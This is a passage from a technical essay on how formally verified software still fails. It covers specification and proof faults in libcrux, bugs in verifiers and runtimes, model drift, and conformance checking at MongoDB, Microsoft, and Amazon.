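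Symbolic Software published the first findings on 5 February 2026. A week later, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He agrees that verified libraries have bugs, but says that over a decade he has repeatedly seen them in interface code while large verified components stayed free of them. His main evidence is HACL*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. It has 135,000 lines of generated C and assembly and about 1,800 lines of unverified C stubs. In nine years, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. Users more often reported bugs in the stubs, usually when they tried the library on a platform the developers didn't test. He says that libcrux is young and only partly verified, and that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code.

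Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* answered this the same day. It criticizes the reply for addressing only two of the six vulnerabilities then known, and describes three new faults in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi counts a fourth such fault, found later in a different algorithm. All four came to light after Bhargavan's statement, so it may well have been true when he wrote it.

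One of the new faults is easy to check by hand. ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key, shrinks numbers to *d* bits and later expands them again. To expand *x*, a program multiplies it by 3329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. Computers usually divide whole numbers by rounding down, so one first adds half the divisor. For *d* = 4 the divisor is 16, and the program should add 8. The specification added 1664, which is half of 3329 and belongs in the formula for shrinking:

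| x (with d = 4) | Standard: (3329x + 8) / 16 | Specification: (3329x + 1664) / 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 104 |
| 1 | 208 | 312 |

Symbolic Software claims that the two formulas disagree on every input for all the values of *d* that matter. This is slightly overstated, since both give 0 for *d* = 11 and *x* = 0, but the specification is clearly wrong.

The Rust code was right, though, so an attempt to prove that it matches the specification would have failed and exposed the mistake, but nobody had completed one. According to Symbolic Software, the build settings made the verifier accept the relevant module without proof. Another of the three faults, a lemma stating that numbers between 0 and 4095 fit into a single bit, survived because its module was on a list of slow ones that the verifier skips by default. Symbolic Software found no automatic check that turned this setting off, which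 is hard to reconcile with Bhargavan's statement that Cryspen accepts a proposed change only after all the code passes verification.

None of these three faults involved code that misbehaved despite a completed proof, so Bhargavan's general experience still holds. But a user who reads that a module is verified will assume that somebody has run the proof, and Cryspen's own status page listed the module with the false lemma as fully verified.

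### Faulty tools and runtimes

A proof also depends on the software that runs the verifier and reports the result. IronFleet's build tool read only the first message in the verifier's output, which gave the number of errors, and missed a second message that appeared if the underlying prover had crashed. The prover in the IronFleet package crashed on startup because the package combined a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries. Together, the two bugs made every program pass, even one that asserted something false. Fonseca and colleagues also found that the verifier reported no errors when they interrupted it halfway through. None of these bugs was in the parts that do the reasoning, though proof-checker kernels have had faults as well.

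Translating code for verification is another weak point. Cryspen's tool hax translates Rust code into the language the company uses for many of its proofs. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) deliberately constructed five programs that each have a security hole but still compile, pass their functional tests and go through hax without a warning. They show that such holes can get past hax, but they don't come from code that Cryspen has released.

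A test of lean-zip in April 2026 found a fault in the runtime, the software that supports a program while it runs. Lean-zip is a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. One of the library's main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data of less than a gigabyte gives back the original. The kirancodes.me blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its writer set an AI agent, Claude, to attack lean-zip. He first removed all theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, for a total of 105,823,818 runs, and also used 48 hand-made attack files modelled on known vulnerabilities in other compression software.

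It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it did find one in Lean's runtime. To store an array of *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes. A 64-bit computer does this sum modulo 2⁶⁴, so for the largest possible *n* it gets

> 24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) ≡ 23 (mod 2⁶⁴)

The runtime then reserves 23 bytes but lets the program read in far more. A 156-byte ZIP file with a stated content size that large was enough to trigger the overflow. The bug affected every version of Lean up to that time and could occur in any Lean program that reads files this way.

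The agent's other finding was a crash in lean-zip itself. No theorem covered the code that reads ZIP archives. This code used the size stated in the file without checking it, and crashed when it tried to allocate several exabytes of memory. The ordinary `unzip` program compares the stated size with the file first.

The writer considers the 105 million runs without a memory error the remarkable result. It is a good result, but I am wary of crediting it to the proofs.

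Lean manages memory automatically and checks array accesses, so an unverified Lean program would probably have few memory errors too. The fuzzers also tested mostly for crashes and memory errors, while the theorem is about recovering the original data.

The smallest example of a runtime that departs from its model is a fault in how Lean cuts pieces out of strings, which Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* made public in September 2026. Lean has a logical definition of the slicing function, which people use in proofs, and compiled code, which runs when a program calls the function. Take the string "abc" and ask for one byte at an astronomically large position:

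| | Result |
|---|---|
| Logical definition | "" (the empty string) |
| Compiled code | "abc" (the whole string) |

Suppose a programmer proves that this slice is empty. The theorem is correct, but the compiled program returns "abc" because the model and the implementation of this short function differ. The mismatch doesn't involve any assumption about users, networks or physics.

In Lean, the disagreement can also let users prove false statements. An optional command, `native_decide`, settles a question by running the compiled code and accepting the answer. With it, a user can prove that the slice is "abc", while ordinary evaluation proves that the slice is "". Together these give "abc" = "", a contradiction that Trail of Bits used to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel was not at fault, since the proof also relies on the compiler. Lean shows this dependence as an extra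 axiom from `native_decide` when asked to list the axioms behind the proof. The fault affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers fixed the memory-safety part within about three hours and the disagreement itself five days after the report.

### Why there is no bug rate

None of these studies measured how many bugs verification prevents. That would require searching equally hard for bugs in a verified and an unverified program that do the same job.

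Fonseca and colleagues also looked at four unverified distributed systems. In a sample of 555 bug reports from one year, 12 concerned the protocols, with at least one in each system. They found no protocol bugs in the verified systems. But the researchers decline to compare the total numbers of bugs, because the unverified systems were as large as 374,000 lines, offered far more features and had many users. Those users reported the bugs in the unverified systems, while specialists found the bugs in the verified systems during an eight-month search. *Study of correctness of verified systems*, MIT's teaching notes on the paper, adds that the verified parts may still contain undiscovered bugs.

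The work on libcrux and lean-zip has no comparison group. Kobeissi did not audit an unverified library with the same effort, and nobody ran the same fuzzers for 19 hours on an ordinary compression library written in Lean. Monniaux and Boulmé say that CompCert's releases have had many orders of magnitude fewer bugs than usual compilers. Part of that difference must come from the other compilers having more users who report bugs.

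The Csmith tests come closest to a fair comparison, because Yang and colleagues used the same program generator on all eleven compilers. However, they measured error rates, over a million random programs, only for versions of the two big open-source compilers, GCC and LLVM. Csmith's programs also contained no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so six years of processor time tested nothing in CompCert that depends on those. Csmith still found optimisation bugs in every other compiler and none in CompCert, and the proof probably deserves much of the credit.

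## How a model and its system drift apart

The model of the Wi-Fi key exchange was incomplete from the beginning. Other models fit at first but later drift, meaning they stop fitting because the system or its surroundings change and the model doesn't.

Refinement makes the definition exact. Let P₁ be the implementation as it runs at one time, and P₂ the implementation as it runs at a later time. The system has drifted from its model if

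> behaviours(P₁) ⊆ behaviours(model), but behaviours(P₂) ⊄ behaviours(model)

The theorem about the model remains true, and its proof still passes, but the theorem no longer applies to the program because the program no longer refines the model. This can happen even when P₁ and P₂ are the same code, since a program's behaviours also depend on its libraries, its hardware and the systems it exchanges messages with.

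Engineers repairing a mismatch will want to know whether the model ever fitted the system. If it did, they can look for the cause among the changes made since the last version it fitted. That search is a waste of time if the model never fitted. In many projects nobody checked the fit at the start, so the engineers have to test an old version to find out.

### A customer who pays twice

An online shop charges each order through a bank. Its program does this:

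```
send a charge request to the bank
wait up to 10 seconds for a reply
if the bank confirms the charge: mark the order as paid
if no reply comes: put the order in a queue for staff to review
```

The shop's engineers want at most one charge request per order. They write a model with four states:

| State of the order | What the model allows next |
|---|---|
| new | charge, which leads to *waiting* |
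| waiting | reply, which leads to *paid*; or timeout, which leads to *review* |
| paid | nothing |
| review | nothing |

Then they run a model checker, a tool that searches every state a model can reach for one that breaks the property. It finds none, because a charge can only happen in the state *new* and no event leads back to *new*, so no order is charged twice. The model's only complete sequences of events are "charge, reply" and "charge, timeout". The implementation produces only these, so it refines the model.

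Some months later the review queue has grown too long, and a programmer changes the last line so that the program sends the request again after a timeout. The program can now do this:

1. Charge. In the model, the order goes from *new* to *waiting*.
2. Timeout. The order goes from *waiting* to *review*.
3. Charge. The model allows nothing in *review*, so this step has no counterpart.

The program can produce the sequence "charge, timeout, charge", which the model does not allow, so the program does not refine the model. If the bank took the money the first time but its reply was lost, the customer pays twice.

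The model checker still finds no error because its input is the model, and the programmer edited a different file. Even if continuous integration reruns it after every change to the code, the checker will work through the same four states and get the same answer. Somebody has to compare the program's behaviour with the model to find the forbidden sequence.

Drift sometimes means that the model is wrong. Suppose the programmer had also attached the order number to each request, and the bank ignored repeats. The retry would be harmless, but the model would still forbid the second request. In that case the engineers should change the model, and prove something about the money taken instead of the requests sent. In *Model-Based Continuous Verification*, Fan, Chen and colleagues reject the usual assumption that the model is right, because code that departs from its model may reflect the real surroundings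 or a requirement that the designers overlooked.

### Where drift comes from

The payment example began with an edit to the code. According to Fan and colleagues, edits often bypass the model when developers reuse parts of an older system or need a quick fix during deployment, and in industry the model and the code often change at the same time. Contiki, a partly verified operating system for small networked devices, received more than 1,000 changes from 43 people in 2018. The talk *Continuous deductive verification with Frama-C*, which covers work on Contiki, warns that the verified code and the actual code may drift too far apart for anyone to call the actual code verified.

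Drift can also start in a dependency. If the shop updates its networking library and the new version resends unanswered requests by default, the program can produce "charge, timeout, charge" without any change to the shop's own code. Krentsel and colleagues describe a program for graphics processors that passes every check and runs correctly, then crashes when a driver update leaves it with less memory.

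The surroundings can change while the software stays the same. At first, the shop's staff check the bank's records for each order in the review queue before charging it by hand. Then a new manager tells them to skip the check, and some customers pay twice. The old procedure was an environment assumption that probably nobody had written down, so it is hard to monitor.

A change in what the owner wants is a borderline case of drift. Suppose the shop starts to offer payment in instalments. The original program still refines its model, and the theorem still applies to it, but the owner no longer wants "at most one charge per order", so the requirement gap has widened. Drift in the strict sense may soon follow, when somebody changes the program to collect the second instalment without updating the model.

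### A new platform

Moving a program to different hardware can change what it does, even if the source code stays the same. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC-Arduino*, studied this for programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and conveyor belts. Open-source verifiers for these controllers generally treat whole numbers as unlimited, or give them a convenient size such as 32 bits. Cheap boards like the Arduino Uno store an ordinary whole number in 16 bits, so it must lie between −32,768 and 32,767. A result outside that range wraps around, meaning the board adds or subtracts 65,536 until it fits.

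Their main example is an alarm for a water tank. The sensor gives a reading from 0 to 1023. The program multiplies it by 100 and divides by 1023 to get a percentage, and sounds the alarm at 80% or more. With 32-bit numbers, the verifier proves that the alarm always sounds when the tank is that full. On a 16-bit board, a reading of 898 goes like this:

> 898 × 100 = 89,800
>
> 89,800 − 65,536 = 24,264
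>
> 24,264 / 1023 ≈ 23.7

The program calculates that the tank is 23% full when it is about 88% full, so the alarm stays off. This alarm can never sound on such a board, because the largest signed 16-bit number divided by 1023 is about 32. A single test with a full tank would have exposed the fault, but some overflows are harder to find by testing.

Dantas and colleagues extended a verifier to use a board's number size and the range of its sensors. They wrote two kinds of program with deliberate overflow bugs. Both kinds passed under the idealised model, failed on all three 16-bit boards they considered, and passed on a 32-bit board. The corrected versions passed in every case.

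When the researchers ran the verifier on 123 real programs with only the number size set to 16 bits, it flagged 54 of them, and every warning was false. A typical warning involved subtracting 5 from a sensor reading of −32,764, which no sensor on these boards can produce. Adding the true sensor range removed all 54 warnings, but the verifier then reached no verdict on those programs. Altogether it proved 32 programs free of overflow, left 91 undecided and found no genuine defect. The researchers also looked through 341 other programs and found none that multiplied by a number as large as 100.

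A change of platform can invalidate a proof, but the dangerous pattern is rare in these collections. They consist mostly of on/off logic and timers, and programs that do more arithmetic on sensor readings may contain it more often. All the results come from models of the boards, since nobody ran the programs on physical ones. The tank alarm counts as drift if engineers proved it correct for a 32-bit controller and later moved it to an Uno. If they wrote it for the Uno but verified it with numbers of unlimited size, the model was wrong from the start.

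A project at MIT found a similar mismatch in xv6, a small operating-system kernel used for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, report that xv6's developers had tested it only on QEMU, a program that imitates a computer. RISC-V processors can automatically record which pages of memory a program has used. QEMU turns this feature on by default, but the official RISC-V specification requires the kernel to turn it on, and xv6 never did. On a processor that follows the specification, xv6 would have run into errors it couldn't handle. The project found the mismatch because its proof used the official specification.

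### Proofs that break when the code changes

The shop's model is separate from its program, so no edit to the program can affect the proof. Other proofs are about the code itself. The proof of xv6, for example, covers the exact bytes of the compiled kernel. Almost any edit moves some of those bytes to new addresses, and every proof that mentions an old address fails until somebody updates it. The main seL4 proof is similarly tied to the C code.

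This table shows what happens when engineers rerun an existing proof after a change that matters:

| What changed | Proof about a separate model | Proof about the code |
|---|---|---|
| The code | passes | fails |
| A library | passes | fails if the proof covers the library |
| The hardware | passes | passes, until somebody updates the hardware model |
| The surroundings | passes | passes |
| What people want | passes | passes |

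Attaching a proof to the code therefore addresses the most frequent source of drift but does little about the others. It also works only if people rerun the proof, which didn't happen for the modules on Cryspen's list of skipped modules. The specification must also cover the behaviour in question, and IronFleet's didn't cover duplicate requests.

Proofs also break when the program is still correct. Ringer, Sergey and colleagues (2020) note in *QED at Large*, a survey of how engineers build large proofs, that a seemingly unrelated change can make a proof fail. Somebody then has to repair the proof to show that the program is still correct.

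### What it costs to keep a proof up to date

In 1979 the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted that changes to programs would defeat formal verification. A small edit can greatly alter what a program does, so an old proof may be of little help with the new version. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) quotes their conclusion that "the discontinuous nature of programming sounds the death knell for verification".

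The history of seL4 supports their worry about effort but not their conclusion. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) estimates that the original proof took about 12 person-years, while *QED at Large* estimates about 20. The developers later added reply capabilities, which let a program answer a message it has received. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* reports that updating the proofs for this one feature took about another person-year. That is between a twentieth and a twelfth of the original effort. The team has kept updating the proofs, which still matched the public source code in 2023, according to *OpenBSD formal driver verification with SeL4* (2023).

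By then the seL4 proofs had grown to well over a million lines, and their size now influences what researchers attempt. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) deals with the timing leaks that seL4's earlier theorem left out. Adding the new argument to the existing proofs would have affected many parts of them, so the researchers first developed it in a separate model. This is a sensible start, but like any other model, the new one can drift from the kernel until somebody connects it to the existing proofs.

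AI agents may make repairs much cheaper. They wrote nearly all of the xv6 proof, about 1.3 million lines for a kernel of 6,657 lines, in 102 days. During that time Kaashoek and Zeldovich moved the proof to a new version of the kernel 26 times and could measure the work for 25 of them:

| Updates to the xv6 kernel | Agent time |
|---|---|
| Cheapest | 2 minutes |
| Median | 35 minutes |
| Most expensive | 12.2 hours |
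| All 25 together | 39.5 hours, or 1.8% of the project's total |

In the case that took the most work, the C code had gained one extra check, so the specification had to change as well as the addresses. Three updates to the processor model took 0.8, 1.7 and 10.9 hours. Checking the whole development takes about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine, which is slow for a test that should run on every change but fine overnight.

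These 35 minutes are not directly comparable to seL4's person-year, because most of the xv6 updates were mechanical, while reply capabilities were a new feature. The xv6 team was also still writing the proof and had the design fresh in mind. Nobody knows yet how long a repair will take in five years. Agents still fail at many proofs, too. *ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent for program verification. On a test of new proofs rather than repairs, its best configuration proved 60% of 280 difficult statements, while the best earlier system proved 47%.

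Amazon's s2n shows how little work rerunning proofs can take when engineers plan for it. It is a library for TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Engineers from Galois and Amazon proved three parts of it correct and added the proofs to continuous integration in November 2016. In roughly the first year, the proofs ran 956 times and people had to update them by hand only three times, always before the code change had finished review. In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Dodds, Launchbury and Magill attribute this to careful initial design. The proof scripts refer to the inputs and outputs of each function but to little of what happens inside, so most code edits don't affect them. The initial work took about three months for each of two parts and eight months for the third.

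The speed required giving up some coverage. For HMAC, the part of s2n that detects tampering with messages, a complete check of the code would have to cover every message length up to about 16,000 bytes. Each run instead checks six lengths, chosen to reach every branch in the code, with three key sizes and six hash functions, and takes about ten minutes. Because it covers every possible message of those lengths, it checks far more than ordinary testing does, but it falls short of a full proof.

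### What the reruns catch

The proofs cover only three parts of s2n, for selected message lengths, and assume that the hash functions are correct, so Dodds and colleagues go too far when they write that, because of the reruns, incorrect code cannot enter production. The published figures count runs and repairs, and don't show how many faulty changes the proofs stopped. There is some indirect evidence that the proofs catch errors, because the team keeps a set of realistic mistakes, such as an extra call to a function that should run only once, and regularly inserts them into the code to check that the proofs fail.

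Rerunning a proof can't reveal a mistake in its setup, because each run repeats the mistake. Amazon also runs proofs in continuous integration for aws-c-common, a general-purpose C library. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) examined these proofs and found problems that had persisted through the automatic runs. When the researchers reported the problems, Amazon reviewed its existing proofs on a large scale and found and fixed many similar ones.

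Nobody seems to have measured how often drift happens. The figures for s2n, seL4 and xv6 cover the effort of maintaining proofs attached to code, where the next proof run reveals drift in the verified part. For separate models like the shop's, researchers would have to go through a project's history and test whether each version of the code still refined the model. Until somebody does that for a good number of projects, nobody can say how far to trust a two-year-old model of a program that people edit every day.

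## Checking the code against the model

An engineer who doubts an old model can compare it with the program as it runs today. Such a comparison is called a conformance check, and there are four main ways to make one:

- *Translation.* A tool translates the code into a prover's language, or generates the code from the model.
- *Trace checking.* Engineers log real runs of the program and check whether the model allows them.
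- *Test generation.* A tool turns the model's behaviours into tests for the program.
- *Differential testing.* Engineers give the model and the program the same random inputs and compare the results.

The aim is usually refinement, which means that the model allows everything the code can do. Only translation addresses all behaviours at once. The other techniques take a sample, and they don't all sample the same inclusion:

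| Technique | Source of the behaviours | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Translation or generation | all of them, by proof or by construction | behaviours(code) ⊆ behaviours(model), if the translator is right |
| Trace checking | runs of the program | a sample of behaviours(code) ⊆ behaviours(model) |
| Test generation | paths through the model | a sample of behaviours(model) ⊆ behaviours(code) |
| Differential testing | random inputs | a sample of both, if each input has exactly one correct result |

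Refinement is a claim about every behaviour of the program, so a single mismatch with the model disproves it, but no number of matches can prove it. For example, the online shop's program charges customers again after a timeout, which its model forbids. If the bank fails to answer one order in 10,000, the chance that a log of 1,000 orders contains no timeout is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%, and such a log would fit the model despite the error.

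### Translating or generating code

Aeneas translates Rust programs into definitions for a prover, and people then prove that these definitions have the specified property. The proof covers every input, but it is about the translation, so a mistake in the translator can make the theorem irrelevant to the running program. Kobeissi exploited this weakness in another translator, hax, with five programs built to get security holes past it. The method also works only on code that the translator can handle.

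Engineers at Amazon Web Services considered this approach for Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what in an application, but decided against it. Cedar's authorizer applies the rules to allow or deny each request. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, say that the tools for verifying Rust could not handle much of the standard library, supported only some styles of code and sometimes struggled with large programs. The team would probably have had to rewrite code to suit the tools with each release. The tools have developed since then, and *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) is about one that the team had considered.

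They also decided against writing Cedar in Lean and shipping the C code that Lean's compiler generates. Few programmers know Lean, and it lacks many useful libraries. Anyone investigating a failure might have had to step through the generated C and work out which line of Lean it came from. C also doesn't prevent memory errors, so a bug in Lean's compiler could have introduced a security vulnerability.

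Another project at Amazon did generate its code. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes a new version of the engine that checks requests for AWS customers' data. The developers wrote it in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and compiled it to Java. They kept the generated Java readable so that people could debug and trust it. A correct compiler preserves what the developers proved, but the specification could still have differed from the existing engine's behavior. So the developers compared the new engine with the old one on 10¹⁵ samples from production before deployment.

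### Trace checking at MongoDB

Trace checking doesn't require anybody to translate the program. It usually goes like this:

1. Engineers add statements to the program that log each event in the model, with the values of the variables that the model mentions.
2. They run the program, in tests or in production.
3. A script turns the log into a sequence of the model's states.
4. A model checker determines whether the model allows that sequence.

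If the shop's log contains "charge, timeout, charge", the check fails at the second charge. But the check can't find behaviour that never occurred in the logged runs, or events that nobody logs. For example, if a networking library automatically resends the request, the shop's code logs one charge while the bank receives two.

In 2020, MongoDB tried trace checking on its main product, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers. One server is the leader, the others copy its log of changes, and a change is committed once a majority of servers have it. The company already had a 345-line TLA+ model of how servers learn which changes are committed. TLA+ is a language for describing a system by its states and the steps allowed between them.

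In *eXtreme Modelling in Practice*, Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer (2020) describe their attempt to automatically check traces from all their tests against all their models. When they turned on logging, 120 of their 423 handwritten tests of the replication code failed. After ten weeks, they had checked traces from five handwritten tests and one randomised test. Only one of the handwritten tests passed, and they gave up.

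They give several reasons:

- *Logging was hard.* Many threads run inside each server at once, and they use locks to keep one another away from data that is changing. To record a consistent set of values, the logging code needed several locks, but taking them in the wrong order could freeze the server. Finding workable places to log took about a month.
- *The model was too simple.* It assumed that there is never more than one leader and that an election happens in a single step. In the real system, two leaders can briefly coexist. The team added or changed 252 lines of the model to bring it closer to the code. This raised the number of states from 42,034 to 371,368 and the time for model checking from 2 seconds to 14 minutes.
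- *The code had a known fault.* When a new server joined, the code counted it towards the majority before its data was safe. The model described the correct behaviour, so one trace departed from it after four steps, and the remaining steps, more than 2,600 of them, went unchecked.
- *The next model would have cost nearly as much.* It would have had different variables, which needed their own log statements and their own script.

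The known fault shows that trace checking can work, since it would have been an important discovery if the team hadn't already known about it. But some of the team's workarounds for mismatches weakened the check. In the real system, new servers copy only the recent part of the leader's log, while in the model they copy all of it, so the script filled in the missing entries. A mistake in that script could have hidden a real bug.

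In *Conformance Checking at MongoDB*, Davis (2025) looks back on the experiment and writes that the traces never matched the model. This is slightly harsher than the original paper, which reported one pass. He still thinks trace checking is worthwhile, but would now make the model and the code agree at the start and fix each difference immediately. He would also model events that are easy to observe, such as network messages, instead of the internal state of a program with many threads.

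### Trace checking at Microsoft

A Microsoft team started from a similar position and succeeded with its Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), a platform for cloud applications that must keep a tamper-proof record. CCF's servers agree on that record using a modified version of Raft, a published protocol that also inspired MongoDB's. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) reports that different people had worked on the model and the C++ code, and that they understood the protocol differently.

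CCF already had a test program that ran the servers in a fixed order with a single clock, which avoided much of MongoDB's trouble with timing. Improving the program and adding 15 log statements took about a day. Getting most traces to match took another two months of an engineer's time, spread over four months. Much of that time went into extending the model checker and finding out whether the model or the code was wrong.

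Some differences were harmless. For example, when a message arrives, the code does in one step what the model does in two, so the engineers set the checker to treat the model's two steps as one. The logs also didn't record lost messages, so the checker could assume a loss at any point. A trace passes if the model allows at least one way of filling in the missing information. Davis knew about this option in 2020 but worried that it would let bugs through, because the checker may fill a gap with something that never happened. This is a real drawback, but the CCF results suggest that checking incomplete logs can still find serious faults.

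The team lists six bugs in the protocol, all fixed before they affected customers:

| Bug | How the team found it |
|---|---|
| During a change of membership, a server could become leader without a majority in each group | 48 hours of model checking on a 128-core machine |
| A leader could commit entries from an earlier leader too soon | People compared the code with the model |
| A refusal from another server could make the leader commit entries | Trace checking, then simulation of the corrected model |
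| A server could delete committed entries | Trace checking of existing tests |
| A server could confirm entries that might not match the leader's | Trace checking, during work on the deletion bug |
| A departing server could stop too early and leave the rest stuck | Simulation, after the team made the model more realistic |

In the bug involving refusals, a small mismatch between the model and the code hid a safety violation. For each server, the leader keeps a number that records how far their logs agree. A refusal left this number unchanged in the model but could lower it in the code. The engineers changed one line of the model to match the code. Simulation, which explores random paths through the model, then found a sequence of 34 states that ended by violating one of the main safety properties. The engineers turned the sequence into an ordinary test and confirmed that the real code violated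 the property too.

Existing tests triggered the deletion bug but passed because the conditions they checked were too weak to catch it. Engineers traditionally add such checks by hand at particular points in a test, whereas trace checking compares the program with the model at every logged step.

The team then applied trace checking to a second model, which describes what CCF's clients can see. This took about one week of an engineer's time. So MongoDB's estimate that each further model would take nearly as much work as the first doesn't hold everywhere, though the second CCF model was much simpler and needed no new log statements in the code.

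Traces can also come from production. Amazon's engineers use P, a language for modelling distributed systems as state machines that exchange messages (unrelated to the program P earlier). By 2025 they were also using PObserve, which, according to P's documentation, checks service logs against the specification in both testing and production. Real users do things that testers don't think of, so production logs can contain behaviours that no test produces. But checking these logs after the fact finds an error such as the double charge only once it has affected a customer.

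### Tests made from the model

Test generation starts with a model checker, which writes out every state the model can reach and every step between those states. Another program turns each path into a test, with a starting state, a list of actions and the expected result. Engineers then run the tests on the code.

The shop's model has two complete paths, and each gives one test. In the first test the bank replies. In the second it doesn't, and the order should end up in the review queue. The program that retries fails the second test. But if somebody adds a "charge again" button that isn't in the model, no test will press it, because every test comes from a path in the model. A generated test can also fail a correct program. The model of the two-seat ticket machine lets the program sell or refuse at the first press. A program that always sells refines that model, yet it would fail a test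 that requires a refusal.

Davis and colleagues used this technique on a separate MongoDB product, Realm Sync, while the trace-checking experiment was under way. Realm Sync let mobile devices change their copies of the data offline and merged the changes later. All devices had to end up with the same data. MongoDB had one version of the merging code in C++ and was writing another in Go, and the two had to merge changes the same way.

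One engineer translated the most complicated part, 21 rules for merging changes to lists, from about 1,000 lines of C++ into TLA+. He limited the model to three devices that each make one change to a list of three elements. The model then had 4,913 behaviours, and a program turned each into a C++ test. All the tests passed. They also reached more of the code than the existing tests did:

| Tests | Branches reached, out of 86 |
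|---|---|
| 36 handwritten tests | 18 (21%) |
| About 8 million runs of a fuzzer | 79 (92%) |
| 4,913 generated tests | 86 (100%) |

A branch is one of the ways a program can continue at a decision point. The work took four weeks, two on the model and two on the test generator.

Model checking exposed the only bug before any generated test ran. When one device swapped two elements and another moved one, the merging code called itself forever. The engineer had copied this mistake into the model, where it crashed the model checker. Randomised testing of the C++ code had missed it. MongoDB dropped the swap operation.

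Full branch coverage is a good result, but it does not cover every behaviour, since a branch can work for three elements and fail for thirty. The engineer also copied the model from the C++, so any mistake he copied would be in the expected results too. The model checker would catch a copied mistake only if it left devices with different data. Davis and colleagues point out, for example, that a rule that always emptied the list would make every device agree.

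Test generation suited Realm Sync because merging always gives the same result for the same changes, so any unexpected result is wrong. In the database server, an election can begin at any moment, so the tests would have had to control the timing of every step. Davis reports that MongoDB has since discontinued the mobile product, but that colleagues have used test generation with a new model of the database's storage layer.

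### The same inputs for both

Differential testing requires a model that can run. Disselkoen and colleagues wrote Cedar's model in Lean, proved theorems about it, and wrote the production code separately in Rust. A generator produces random rules, data and requests, which both the model and the Rust code process. Any difference in their answers is a bug in one or the other.

The team also used property-based testing, which checks a stated property of the Rust code on random inputs and needs no model. For example, if the program prints a rule as text and reads the text back in, it should get the same rule. Together the methods found 25 bugs:

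| Method | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Writing the Lean model and proving theorems | 4 |
| Comparing the model with the Rust code | 10 |
| Testing properties of the Rust code | 11 |

All four bugs found during the proof work were in the validator, which checks in advance that a rule will not cause certain errors. One bug could make the validator run forever, and a proof attempt exposed it because Lean requires proof that a function terminates. Random testing had missed this bug because the inputs that trigger it are extremely rare.

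The comparison also exposed mistakes in the model, such as rejecting a valid internet address. In another case, the model and the code used different but reasonable definitions of text length, only one of which counted bytes. The team removed the feature because they decided it would confuse users.

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that random testing missed. Three needed inputs that the generator could have produced but didn't. Three others needed malformed input, which the generator never produced, and the last three were in functions that no test called. More computing time would help only with the first kind, and the team was already testing each property for six hours a day. Better inputs may help more. One generator produced rules in which 35.5% of the conditions were just "true" or "false", so the team wrote another that reduced the figure to 9.7%.

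Amazon's S3 storage service uses a similar method for ShardStore, the program that keeps customers' data on disk. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes simple models totaling 450 lines, compared with 44,048 lines of production code. The real index is a complicated structure on disk, while its model is an ordinary lookup table in memory. A test applies the same random sequence of operations, such as storing a value, reading it back or restarting, to both and compares them after each step.

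Crashes and disk errors need looser rules. A crash may lose recent changes that haven't reached the disk, so the model has to state which changes can be lost. After a simulated disk error, a read may return nothing but must not return wrong data. The model allows more than one result in these cases, so the test samples only whether the code's result is one of them, which is the inclusion that refinement needs. Separate tools vary the order in which threads run. The team had no effective automatic check for crashes while several threads were running.

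These checks stopped 16 bugs from reaching production: five in ordinary operation, five involving crashes and six involving threads. Two of the 16 were in the models. One of the others could lose data only if a crash split a record at the end of a page and the lost part of its random identifier matched the two bytes that begin every record.

The ShardStore team runs tens of millions of random sequences before each deployment. If ten million independent sequences produce no mismatch, we can be 95% confident that the mismatch rate is below about three in ten million (the usual formula is 3 divided by the number of runs). This bound applies only to sequences from the same generator with the same settings. ShardStore's tests missed one bug because they all used a very large cache, so they rarely reached the code for data that isn't in the cache. Someone found the bug in code review, and the tests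 also found it after the team made the cache smaller.

### Code that the modellers left out

All these checks depend on somebody knowing which parts of the code matter. Modellers of a large program leave out most of it because they judge it irrelevant to the property they want to prove, and they can be wrong. *Symbolic Software Model Validation* (Sturton, Sinha and colleagues, 2013) proposes a way to check that judgement.

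One of their examples is an FTP server, a program for transferring files, where the property concerns the variable `logged_in`. A text search for assignments to this variable finds only one, in the function that checks the password. To find out whether any other code changes the variable, the researchers did the following:

1. They added a second copy of the user's login record, including `logged_in`, and updated it only after the known assignment.
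2. They added checks that the variable and its copy are equal, in the server's main loop and just before the known assignment.
3. They ran the program with a symbolic execution tool, which treats inputs as unknowns and follows every branch that some input could take, and looked for a path on which a check fails.

The tool found one in less than three minutes. If a logged-in user sends `USER` again, the server zeroes the whole login record, including `logged_in`. The text search missed this because that code never names the variable. Trace checking could have missed it too, if the log statement had been placed only at the known assignment.

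Sturton and colleagues also check that each modelled operation does everything the code does. In a processor emulator, the code raises a page fault (an error for forbidden memory access) if the privilege level equals 3. The model raises one if the last two binary digits of the level are both 1. The two agree for levels 0 to 3, but at level 7, which is 111 in binary, only the model raises a fault. Real processors have no level 7, but the emulator's code doesn't rule it out, so the modeller had relied on an unwritten assumption.

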